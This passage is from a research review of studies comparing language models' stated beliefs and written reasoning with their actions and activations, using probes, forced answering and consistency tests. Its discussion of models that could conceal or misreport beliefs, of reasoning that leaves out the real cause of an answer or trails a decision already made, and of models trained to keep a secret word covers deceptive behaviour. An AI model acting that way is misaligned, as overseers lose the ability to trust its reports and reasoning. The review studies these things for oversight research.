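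The fitted values are also a weak guide to the agent's preferences. On new states, they predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four actions. In a separate four-room grid test, the same kind of model predicted 45.4% of the agent's moves, but reached 96.0% when the researchers trained and tested it on optimal moves. The activations therefore contain enough information to find good moves, even though the agent often does not make them. Optimal moves would be easier to predict in any case, because they are more regular than the moves of an agent that samples its actions with some randomness.

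### Reporting a wall and walking into it

Okcu and colleagues also asked the model direct questions, such as whether the cell to its left was a wall. In three decisions where the model had tried to walk into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

Three cases can show that such failures happen, but not how often. The model also answered in a separate run, so the question may have drawn its attention to the wall, while in the original run it may never have checked that cell. The cases therefore show that the model could report the wall when asked, but not whether it had represented the wall when it moved.

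For 15 decisions, the researchers compared the model's answers with probes trained to detect neighbouring walls. The answers were always right, while the probes were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction and on whether they read the activations before or after reasoning. Sobotka and colleagues mostly found the opposite, with probes more accurate than answers. The model can read the walls from the prompt, but it has to infer a poker opponent's card, which it may do badly when it must answer at once.

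The model's self-reports also appeared much less accurate when the researchers used its single most likely answer instead of the most common of ten sampled answers. In 33 states from runs with mistakes, the single most likely answer about whether the key was next to the model was correct 67.4% of the time, while the most common sampled answer was correct 97.0% of the time.

### When the choice settles

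Okcu and colleagues tracked 1,276 decisions by stopping the model's reasoning text at up to 80 points in each and making the model choose immediately. The *commitment point* is the first tested point after which the preferred action never changes. Researchers can identify it only afterwards, because even when the model gave an action a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance of a later switch.

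On average, the model gave its eventual action a probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the final quarter. The preferred action changed six times before settling, which happened at a median of 49% of the way through. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence that stated the final choice. The preference had settled before that sentence in about 99.9% of these cases, typically by 523 tokens. Other researchers have found that models settle similarly early when they answer questions.

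Written reasoning could still have shaped the choice, because much of it came before commitment. In only 37% of decisions, the preference settled before the text mentioned any direction as a possible move. The share of sentences describing the grid fell from 68% before commitment to 29% afterwards, and more of the text was then about working out the solution.

The researchers then checked whether the model's preference changed because it had corrected a mistake about the grid. They repeatedly asked it six questions about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. Its accuracy was 82.8% before the commitment point and 83.0% after it, while its answers became slightly more certain. Only 14 of the 682 changes in preferred action coincided with a change in whether any of the six answers was correct. The preference changed from an optimal action to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these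 cases all six answers were correct throughout.

Mistaken beliefs about these six facts therefore explain few of the changes, but the questions did not cover the route. A model could identify every neighbouring cell correctly and still change which corridor it treats as the way to the key. The answers did help predict when the model would soon lose an optimal preference. Adding them to a predictor based on the model's action probabilities and progress raised the predictor's average precision from 0.273 to 0.334, compared with 0.066 for random ranking.

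The researchers also grouped the activations for each sentence into 12 clusters, four of which were unusually common when the preferred action changed. The same four were common whether the new action was better or worse, so they seem to indicate a change in preference rather than the discovery of an error.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues tested what controls the model's choice of action by editing its reasoning. They took the prompt from one decision and added part of the reasoning from another decision that ended in a different action. The model gave the other decision's action a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the original action only 0.13 to 0.17. This happened even when they used only the first tenth of the reasoning.

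The researchers could also change the model's choice by inserting a one-sentence claim that its second-ranked action was correct. If the probability of the eventual action was below 0.7, the model always switched to the suggested one. If it was at least 0.95, the model switched 62.5% of the time. A similar sentence that named no action changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases.

Editing the activations had a much smaller effect. The researchers chose to edit them at about the last 12 reasoning tokens, from which they could predict how decisive the model was.

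| Edit to the activations | How often it produced the intended action |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with the target action | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replace a small part with activations from another decision | 0% |
| Replace the full activations for these tokens at one layer | 20.8% |

These much lower figures aren't directly comparable with the 70% that Sobotka and colleagues achieved in matrix games. Sobotka and colleagues counted any movement of the probabilities towards the target, while Okcu and colleagues required it to become the model's top choice.

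The text and activation edits were also unequal. An inserted sentence names the action and is available to every later layer. An edit to 12 tokens at one layer leaves the grid and all the earlier reasoning in place, and these may still support the original action. Although decisiveness can be predicted from those tokens, they may not determine which direction the model chooses.

Neither kind of edit changed the model's representation of the grid. The inserted sentence gave the correct move but didn't mention a new wall or a different location for the key. A more direct test would change the decoded position of a wall and check whether the agent avoids the new position.

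## Inferring beliefs from choices, without opening the model

Outside researchers usually can't read the activations of commercial models, so they can't train probes on them. They can still ask a model for a probability, ask it separately to make a decision, and check whether the decision is consistent with the probability.

### Choices that carry extra information

Suppose a model reads the records of 100 patients, states a 30% risk of illness for each, and then recommends treatment for 40. Of those 40, 18 are ill (45%), and of the other 60, 12 are ill (20%). Since 30 of the 100 are ill, the stated risk is right on average. But it was the same for everyone, so the model could not have used it to select a group more than twice as likely to be ill as the rest. Something in the records that predicts illness affected the treatment decisions but not the stated risk.

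Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turn this idea into a test. Let $\theta$ be the true condition, $p$ the stated probability and $a$ the action. If $p$ sums up everything the model knows about $\theta$ when it chooses, then among patients with the same $p$, the action should carry no further information:

$$\Pr(\theta \mid p, a) = \Pr(\theta \mid p)$$

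This is called conditional independence. In the example, the left side is 0.45 for treated patients and 0.20 for untreated ones, while the right side is 0.30, so the model fails.

Neither random choices nor unusual preferences can explain the failure. If the model had picked 40 patients at random, about 30% of each group would have been ill. A strong preference for avoiding missed illnesses might lead a model to treat everyone with a 30% risk, but it would not help the model find the sicker patients. Researchers can therefore run the test without knowing the model's preferences.

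The test does assume that the agent is roughly rational. Given a belief $b$, the agent chooses the action probabilities $q_a$ that maximise

$$\sum_a q_a\, \mathbb{E}_b[u(a,\theta)] - C(q)$$

where $u(a,\theta)$ is the value of action $a$ when the condition is $\theta$, and $C$ is a penalty that allows some randomness in the choice. The value may depend on the action and the true condition, but not on other details of the case. This matters if a model follows a rule such as "treat everyone over 70". Older patients are ill more often, so the model would fail the test even if it had never estimated anyone's risk. Yamin and colleagues count such a rule as part of the agent's belief because behaviour alone cannot separate the two.

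The second condition is that, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill. Without this condition, a model that stated random numbers and acted at random would pass. If a model meets both conditions, its data look just like those of some roughly rational agent that really holds the stated beliefs.

### Results on four diagnostic tasks

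Yamin and colleagues tested four diagnoses: heart disease, diabetes, and colic and fever in children. The heart disease and diabetes cases came from real patient and survey data, and the other two from probability models built by a paediatric expert. For each diagnosis, they used 200 patient descriptions, with five repetitions. The model stated a probability in one conversation and, in a separate one, chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

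All 16 model-task combinations failed the conditional-independence test. To measure how large the failures were, the researchers trained two predictors of the true condition, one on the stated probability alone and one on both the stated probability and the action. The table shows the percentage by which adding the action reduced the average squared error on new patients. A negative number means that adding the action made the predictions worse.

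| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4 | 9.9 | 22.4 | 14.6 |
| Colic | 6.3 | 6.9 | −3.5 | 11.1 |
| Fever | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 30.1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 15.2 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. The averages support this, but the discrepancies for heart disease are much larger. A small percentage can also correspond to a considerable difference between patients. In the worked example, 45% of one group and 20% of the other are ill, yet knowing the action reduces the squared error by only 7%, from 0.21 to 0.195.

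Correcting the stated probabilities for general over- or underconfidence did not remove the failures. Such a correction replaces every 30% with the same new number, so it cannot separate patients who received the same estimate. Nine combinations clearly met the second condition, six were consistent with a weaker version of it, and Llama's fever diagnoses violated it.

### Noise in the stated probability

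A model can fail the test just because its stated probabilities are imprecise, even if it leaves out nothing it knows. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question, the stated probabilities typically varied by about 0.10. Suppose a model estimates one patient's risk at 0.20 and another's at 0.40, and treats anyone whose estimated risk is above 0.30. If each stated number can be off by 0.10, the model will sometimes state 0.30 for both. Among patients with a stated risk of 0.30, those it treats will then be ill more often than those it doesn't.

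Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for this noise by treating the belief as an unknown number $z$ that each answer reflects imperfectly. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they assumed that

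$$\log\frac{\Pr(a_j = 1)}{\Pr(a_j = 0)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

They estimated $z$ from one kind of answer and used it to predict the other. For highly capable models, the predictions correctly ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second unknown number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of $z$, especially in the most capable models.

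These results show that the models' answers are consistent with one another, but not that they are sincere. A model that kept up the same pretence across all 16 questions would also be easy to describe with a single $z$.

### Decisions with known stakes

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch. Models often stated their uncertainty accurately but did not use it to limit their losses, even when errors carried severe penalties. The conditional-independence test can miss this problem because an action that never changes carries no information, so a model that always answers, however unsure it says it is, will pass. Researchers need to know the stakes to call that choice a mistake.

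Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, specified the cost of each error and gave models data from which the correct probability could be calculated. They split the loss from a decision into two parts:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{belief}} + R_{\text{opt}}$$

The first part is the loss the model would incur if it acted perfectly on its stated belief. The second is the extra loss from the action it actually took, and it can be negative.

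Suppose a patient's true risk is 45%, and the penalty is 2 points for missing an illness and 1 point for unnecessary treatment. Treatment is the better choice whenever the risk is above one third. A model that states a risk of 30% should therefore withhold treatment, for an expected penalty of $0.45 \times 2 = 0.90$. If it treats the patient anyway, the expected penalty is 0.55. So $R_{\text{belief}}$ is 0.35, $R_{\text{opt}}$ is −0.35 and the total loss is zero. Sun and colleagues note that a negative $R_{\text{opt}}$ may mean that the model based its decision on a different belief from the one it reported. A single case could be luck, so the evidence has to come from a pattern across many decisions.

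A positive $R_{\text{opt}}$ resembles the belief-action gap Sobotka and colleagues measured in games, but it can have more than one cause. Sun and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5.5 the probabilities directly. With medium reasoning, it reliably chose the best action, so its earlier losses probably came from a mismatch between the belief it reported and the one it acted on. Without reasoning, it chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time, which suggests that it also had trouble using the probabilities to choose an action.

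Researchers can also estimate a belief from choices alone. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) did this for agents that select experiments. For each component of an experiment, such as one position in a protein, the method counts how often the agent picks each option and mixes those frequencies with a uniform distribution, which gets a weight of $n/(n+b)$ for $n$ options and $b$ experiments in a batch. If an agent uses the same amino acid, out of 20, in all ten experiments, the method assigns that amino acid a probability of only 0.37. The estimate also ignores combinations of components that work only together. An agent may choose an experiment because it is unsure of the result, so frequent selection doesn't necessarily mean it expects success.

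### Chess with a hidden royal piece

In the chess variant Joshi designed, a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. This is the king at first, but from the fourth turn a player can secretly transfer royal status to another piece. At every turn, the model chose a move and listed the pieces it considered most likely to be royal, with a probability for each and the remaining probability assigned to all the others. The game software recorded which piece was actually royal.

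Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite played two batches of games against a simple chess program. When it captured a piece to which it had given a probability of at least 0.5, it was right in 0 of 22 cases in the first batch and 1 of 40 in the second. Across all captures, its squared error was about seven times that of a guess that spread probability evenly over the opponent's remaining pieces. Other models were right more often, though the samples were small: GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8.

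The model had a low success rate, but the task had no obvious answer. The opponent transferred royal status at nearly random times, and once transfers were possible, no method Joshi tried, including a hand-built tracker, reliably beat guessing evenly among the pieces. The opponent also preferred to give royal status to well-protected pieces, so the pieces the model could capture were less likely to be royal. The model's mistake was stating high confidence when the evidence supported only a low probability for each piece.

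The captures are also a poor guide to what the model believed. In one analysis of 91 captures, 74% took a piece that the model had not listed as possibly royal, probably for ordinary chess reasons. In one game, the model gave two pieces a 70% and a 20% chance of being royal and a third piece zero, then captured the third and won because it was royal. The study shows that stated confidence can be badly wrong when the model acts. It does not show a report gap, because nobody checked whether the activations held a better estimate.

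A follow-up, Joshi's *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026), found that the result depends on both the model and the set-up. Joshi ran new games and scored the probabilities for all the pieces the model listed, whether or not it captured them. With the original set-up, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was again worse than an even guess, by 0.053 in squared error. With a rebuilt set-up on the same day, the difference was 0.010, too small to distinguish from zero, though two larger runs gave 0.024 and 0.026. The rebuilt set-up changed six things, including turning on reasoning and asking for the move and the belief separately, so the cause is unclear.

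Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 did slightly better than an even guess under similar conditions. Their actions also fitted their stated beliefs more closely. In one set of games, there were 70 times when Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a probability of at least 0.5 to a royal piece within its reach, and it captured the piece in 65 of them.

### Belief inertia in household tasks

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that do household tasks in a text-based simulation. An agent looking for a knife might read that a knife is on the table, then reason that it still needs to find one. The researchers call the underlying failure "belief inertia", in which the agent keeps an earlier expectation despite contrary evidence.

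What they call probing consists of asking questions, like the "verbal probe" in the poker study. They add a yes-or-no question to the agent's history $h$, such as whether a key is in a box, and compare the scores $\ell$ that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word. They then subtract the same difference for the question without any history, to remove a general preference for one answer:

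$$\beta = \big[\ell_{\text{yes}}(h) - \ell_{\text{no}}(h)\big] - \big[\ell_{\text{yes}}(\varnothing) - \ell_{\text{no}}(\varnothing)\big]$$

The result is a stated belief.

Wang and colleagues applied this to 100 cases where the agent's reasoning had ignored a new observation. Before the preceding action, the agent favoured neither answer. After the action, but before seeing its result, it strongly favoured the wrong one. The observation then moved it only slightly towards the right one. The wrong final answers are unsurprising, because the researchers had selected cases where the agent ignored the observation. The more informative finding is that the error began as a wrong expectation about the action's result. Long histories were not the main cause, since 95% of the cases showed the same failure when the agent saw only the last two turns.

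To check their method, the researchers compared its answers with the agent's next written thought in 100 cases. The two agreed 96% of the time when the thought implied "no" and 92% when it implied "yes", so the answers are a good guide to the agent's reasoning text. But both are outputs of the same model, so their agreement cannot rule out that the activations represented the knife but later computation didn't use it.

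Adding a description of the true situation to the history corrected the agents' answers and helped them succeed more often, so they could use the information when someone restated it. Wang and colleagues also had agents write down what they expected, compare it with what they saw, and update a written belief. In unfamiliar settings, this raised one small model's success rate from 70.8% to 79.1%.

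### Inability and unwillingness to report

The model that states a 30% risk for everyone but treats the sicker patients more often may have learned to recognise who needs treatment without being able to turn that into a probability. Sun and colleagues found evidence that training can have this effect. When they rewarded models only for good decisions, the decisions improved but the stated beliefs did not. Alternatively, the model may be able to report 45% and 20% but say 30% on purpose. The stated numbers, treatments and outcomes would be identical in both cases, so the conditional-independence test cannot distinguish them. That requires a test for concealment.

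The choices also don't show where the extra information is held. The activations might contain an estimate of each patient's risk, or the model might choose a treatment from details in the record without estimating the risk. Or it might estimate the risk only in the conversation where it has to decide.

Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass the test. In the example, the model could state 30% for every patient and then choose whom to treat at random. Its choices would no longer reveal what it knew, but it would treat fewer of the patients who were ill.

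## Answers settled before the written reasoning says so

In poker, the unobserved state was the opponent's card, a fact about the world. When a language model reasons in text before answering a question, its eventual answer is also unknown, but that is a fact about the model itself. Researchers have tried to predict this answer while the model is still writing and compared their predictions with what the text has revealed so far.

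Predicting a model's answer before it is written differs from decoding its belief about a card, because the card exists before the model reads the bets, while the answer may not exist until the model has worked it out. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the answer the model goes on to give, even if that answer is wrong. The answer may also be undecided, because models usually pick their tokens with some randomness. If a model restarted many times from the same sentence would answer B in 70% of the runs, no probe can correctly predict its answer from that sentence more than 70% of the time in the long run. In other cases, the question alone is enough to predict the answer. Anyone who knows that air is mostly nitrogen can predict what a good model will say about it without looking inside the model.

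### From omitted hints to timing

The question grew out of tests of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reviews this work. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models justified biased answers with convincing but misleading reasoning. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes and measured how much the answers worsened. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added hints to test questions, and models revealed their use of the hints in less than 20% of samples.

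These tests show that reasoning text can leave out the cause of an answer. They provide less evidence about when the model arrived at the answer. Later studies have investigated the timing by reading the model's activations or interrupting it.

### Three ways to predict the answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large models that reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mainly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions that often take several steps. The researchers used three methods to predict each model's final choice from successively longer portions of its reasoning.

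In the first, forced answering, the researchers cut the reasoning off, inserted the beginning of an answer, and read the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D. In the second, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far. They told this monitor to infer what the first model would choose, without solving the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

The third method was an attention probe. The linear probes in the poker study read the activations at a single token. An attention probe reads the activations at all the tokens so far and learns which ones to give more weight. In its simplest form, it computes

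$$\mathbf{z} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathbf{h}_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{h}_t}}{\sum_s e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{h}_s}}$$

where $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$ and $\mathbf{q}$ is a learned vector. A linear classifier then predicts the answer from $\mathbf{z}$. The researchers trained the probe on beginnings of MMLU-Redux reasoning texts, cut at random points and labelled with the model's own final choice. They applied the same probe to GPQA-Diamond without retraining it.

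Averaged over all positions in R1's reasoning on new MMLU-Redux questions, the attention probe predicted the final choice 88% of the time. A linear probe did so 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The linear probe reads one token at a time, and the model apparently doesn't encode its answer at every token. While R1 is writing about option C, the current activations may contain little about a preference for B that earlier tokens encode. Both the model and an attention probe can use those earlier tokens.

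This may explain an earlier negative result. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* describes single-token probes on Google's Gemma 3 27B whose accuracy stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens of reasoning texts that averaged 260 tokens. The post concluded that the model mostly computes its answer at the end, but suggested attention probes as a further test. Its questions were also harder than those in MMLU-Redux, so the model may have settled on its answers later.

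Boppana and colleagues also trained an attention probe on random labels. It scored 28%, and they concluded that the probe trained on real labels reads out an answer instead of computing one. This control is weak because random labels contain no pattern to learn, so even a probe capable of computing answers would score poorly. Forced answering is better evidence because it uses no trained predictor, and it too recovered the final choice early on MMLU-Redux.

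### Measuring performativity

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at the start and improved more gradually.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when the model is already strongly confident of its final answer but keeps writing without revealing it. They measured this by comparing how fast the methods improve:

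$$\text{performativity} = |\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}|$$

Each $\Delta$ is the average slope of a method's accuracy over the text. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.85 at the start to 0.95 at the end, and the monitor's from 0.45 to 0.95. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.50, so performativity is 0.40. The researchers also calculated performativity with forced answering in place of the probe.

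| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very large for R1 but only about twofold for GPT-OSS. Performativity also doesn't capture a constant gap, since a monitor that stayed 40 points behind the probe throughout would have the same slope and therefore a performativity of zero. Part of the gap comes from the monitor's instructions, which were to reply "N/A" when in doubt, whereas the probe was trained on labelled examples.

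Smaller versions of R1 had less predictable answers. On MMLU-Redux, the probe's average accuracy rose from 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version to 73% for the 32-billion-parameter version. The smallest model's answer was almost unpredictable at the start of the text and became predictable mainly in the second half. A small model may need to work through the steps of a question that a large model answers from memory.

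### Backtracking and sudden realisations

Reasoning texts often contain phrases such as "wait" or "I see now", where the model seems to change course. Boppana and colleagues found fewer of these when the probe was confident throughout, which suggests they are not only a habit of style. In 215 of 522 R1 texts on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. Those texts had 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

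The paper's abstract says that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, which overstates a twofold difference. Their timing also doesn't reliably indicate when the probe's prediction shifts. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift as in stretches without one. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results depended on the model and on how the researchers defined a shift.

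When R1 was asked about the term "New World Order", it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe stayed above 90% on the same answer throughout. On a question about Python 3, by contrast, the probe first predicted an answer that fits Python 2. Its prediction changed around step 38, when R1 wrote about the difference between the versions.

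### How much text can be cut

Boppana and colleagues also stopped the reasoning once the probe's confidence reached a threshold and used the probe's prediction as the answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary from the company where most of the researchers work, gives results for a 95% threshold. Stopping early cut R1's tokens by 68% on MMLU-Redux and 33% on GPQA-Diamond, with 97% and 101% of the original accuracy. It cut GPT-OSS's tokens by 61% and 26%, with 95% and 98% of the original accuracy. Most of the omitted text therefore did not affect whether the answer was right, but some of it did on MMLU-Redux.

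### The commitment boundary

An early answer is unsurprising when the model could have answered from memory. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, therefore excluded texts where the model was already right without reasoning, and kept only those where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. They tested GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond, and forced each model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning.

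Let $p_i$ be the model's confidence in its forced answer after sentence $i$. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest increase, $p_i - p_{i-1}$. For GPT-OSS on competition mathematics, this increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually emerged suddenly. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma's reasoning and 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS's. As with the commitment points in the grid world, researchers can locate the boundary only after the reasoning is complete.

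Scalena and colleagues found that the boundary's position depended more on the model family than on the task's difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasised difficulty. The results are compatible because Scalena and colleagues had already removed the questions that needed no reasoning. Even on the remaining questions, models wrote a good deal more text after their answer had stabilised.

Before the boundary, many texts contained confident guesses that the model later dropped. On math problems, GPT-OSS's texts with such guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. A probe that detects an early guess may be detecting a real but temporary preference, which would look in hindsight like a settled answer if the model happened to keep it.

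Scalena and colleagues trained an attention probe to distinguish temporary guesses from final ones. For GPT-OSS, the probe detected the point where a guess became final at most two sentences late in 92% of the mathematics texts. It fired too early in 6% of them, and in up to 20% of texts on other kinds of question. Activations therefore carry some information about whether a guess will last, although the probe may also use clues such as the wording of the text.

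The researchers then tested whether the later text still mattered. In GPT-OSS's responses to harder mathematics problems, they changed some of the numbers by up to 5 and made the model answer again. The model kept its answer in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, compared with 61% when they changed 20% of those before it. When they changed half the numbers, the rates were 72% for changes after the boundary and 27% for changes before it.

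Part of this difference comes from the design. In the first condition the model still had its intact reasoning up to the boundary, while in the second it had only the corrupted text. Scalena and colleagues describe the later steps as having little to no impact on the answer, yet corrupting half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs. Later text can still change an answer that is settled in the sense that the model would give it if stopped. The researchers acknowledge that forcing an answer may also push the model to choose when it would otherwise have kept deliberating.

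*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) shows that before any reasoning, the model's probabilities on forecasting questions were spread over several candidates, which a single forced answer would hide. Reasoning then narrowed the choice, but it raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on questions like those in training.

### Answers before the first word of reasoning

Cox and colleagues tested whether a model's answer could be read from its activations before it wrote any reasoning. They gave yes-or-no questions to five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with up to 9 billion parameters, and trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt. Linear probes can work here because they read one fixed position, just before the reply starts. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, which is 0.5 for guessing.

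The AUC for predicting the model's answer was at least 0.988 on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 on judging statements about sports, and only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Reasoning generally improved accuracy most on logical deduction, so the answer was hardest to predict on the task where the model most needed to reason.

Steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than steering by the same amount in random directions. The written reasoning sometimes changed to fit the new answer. For example, a model steered towards "plausible" wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player. But the researchers steered at every token, including those of the answer, so part of the effect may have come from changing the final choice directly. In a model trained to reason at length, they could decode answers to some extent but had little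 success changing them.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger results for a different choice, whether to call a tool such as a search function. In Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B, probes predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.90 before the first token of reasoning. Steering flipped 7% to 79% of choices, depending on the model and task, while steering along an unrelated direction flipped none. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a tool for setting the volume, Qwen3 normally explained that it could not, but under steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

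The steering results show that this direction can affect the choice. They are weaker evidence that the unsteered model had already decided. Some prompts offered no tools, so the choice was predictable from the prompt alone. A probe may also have learned which kinds of request usually lead to a tool call. Comparing the probe with a predictor given only the prompt would help show whether the probe detects a decision or just features of the prompt.

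*Why2Speak* (2026) tested whether a model's activations predict its decision about whether to intervene better than the text does. Before reasoning began, the activations added little to what the text already predicted. With reasoning switched off, a probe at the same position had an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text. The probe could therefore detect a decision when the model had to make one immediately, which suggests that the model decided later when reasoning was on.

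*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that probes could also predict early whether a model would refuse a request. At the first token of reasoning, their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for refusing and complying) was 76% to 88%. The text-based control used only that token's text, not the prompt, so the probes may partly have been detecting how harmful the prompt was.

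### The final answer or the next word

A model's activations must also contain what it needs to write its next words. If those words name the answer, a probe can find the answer in the activations even if the model has only just reached it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with artificial puzzles. Qwen3.5 4B solved 99% of them when it wrote out its reasoning first. They trained two probes at the same token, just before the model named a wrong option and before it had named the right one. The probe for the option about to appear was right 97% of the time, while the probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing.

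The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. The probe was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before.

Han and colleagues found the opposite on MMLU questions. Using Qwen3 8B and a probe that read all the text so far, they could decode the final answer much better than the next option the model would mention. The model, questions and probe all changed between the two experiments, so the cause of the difference is unclear, but the MMLU result supports what Boppana and colleagues found on similar questions.

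There is also evidence from arithmetic that models reach their answers late. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small Qwen models after each step of school mathematics problems. Of the answers they eventually got right, fewer than 4% were available after the first step.

### Checking or habit

A model that keeps writing after it has settled on an answer is not necessarily hiding anything. Boppana and colleagues point out that training mainly rewards correct final answers, so the model has little reason to announce an answer as soon as it has one. Goodfire adds that "performative" does not imply deception, and that it may be rational for the model to keep writing when only accuracy counts. None of these experiments tested for hidden motives, such as unstated reasoning about a grader.

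Some of the text a model writes after reaching an answer is useful checking. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first candidate answer in a reasoning text with the final one. The text after the first candidate made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4% to 3.5%. Models also reflected more on easier problems than on harder ones, so the reflection looks more like habit than a response to doubt.

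In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in nine models on seven sets of questions. They converted intermediate activations into next-token probabilities and treated the model as committed when the correct answer's probability exceeded 0.3. At 62% of steps, this measure agreed with whether the text had already stated the answer. They classed 58% of the mismatches as "confabulated" steps, where the text continues but the probability hardly moves. The answer stayed the same during these steps, which is unsurprising because the definition requires a nearly constant probability. Their replacement test is more informative, since it found that changing the text of such steps left accuracy essentially unchanged.

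If continuing to write after settling on an answer is a habit, training should be able to reduce it. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) withheld reward from reasoning texts that a probe classified as mostly steps written after the model had committed to an answer. On programming problems, the share of flagged texts fell from 27% to 8%. A separate judge model, which did not see the probe's scores, rated 73% of the texts as faithful, up from 49%. Penalising length instead made the texts shorter but raised the flagged share to 37%, so shorter reasoning does not necessarily contain less padding.

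The effect on accuracy was mixed. The new method's score peaked at 37% during training, compared with 30% for ordinary training. In the final test, however, it solved about 24 of 131 problems, compared with 28 for ordinary training. With so few problems, the difference could be due to chance, or the new method may have removed some useful checks along with the padding.

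## Models given a hidden content on purpose

Researchers can check a poker probe's output against the opponent's real card, but they do not know what the model itself inferred about that card. They can avoid this problem by putting known content into a model, then looking for it in the activations and in the model's output. They have done this by training models to keep secrets, adding vectors to models' activations, and giving models the role of someone with mistaken beliefs.

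### A secret word

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without saying it. For *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play the game, each with a different common noun as its secret word. In the training conversations, the assistant gave hints, and the user guessed wrongly or asked for another hint. The noun never appeared, so each copy had to infer it. After training, the models gave good new hints but rarely stated the word, even under pressure. Training stored the word in the weights, so a Taboo model has the same word on every turn, unlike a plain chat model playing Hangman.

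The researchers looked for the word with the *logit lens*. A transformer normally converts only its last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer $\ell$:

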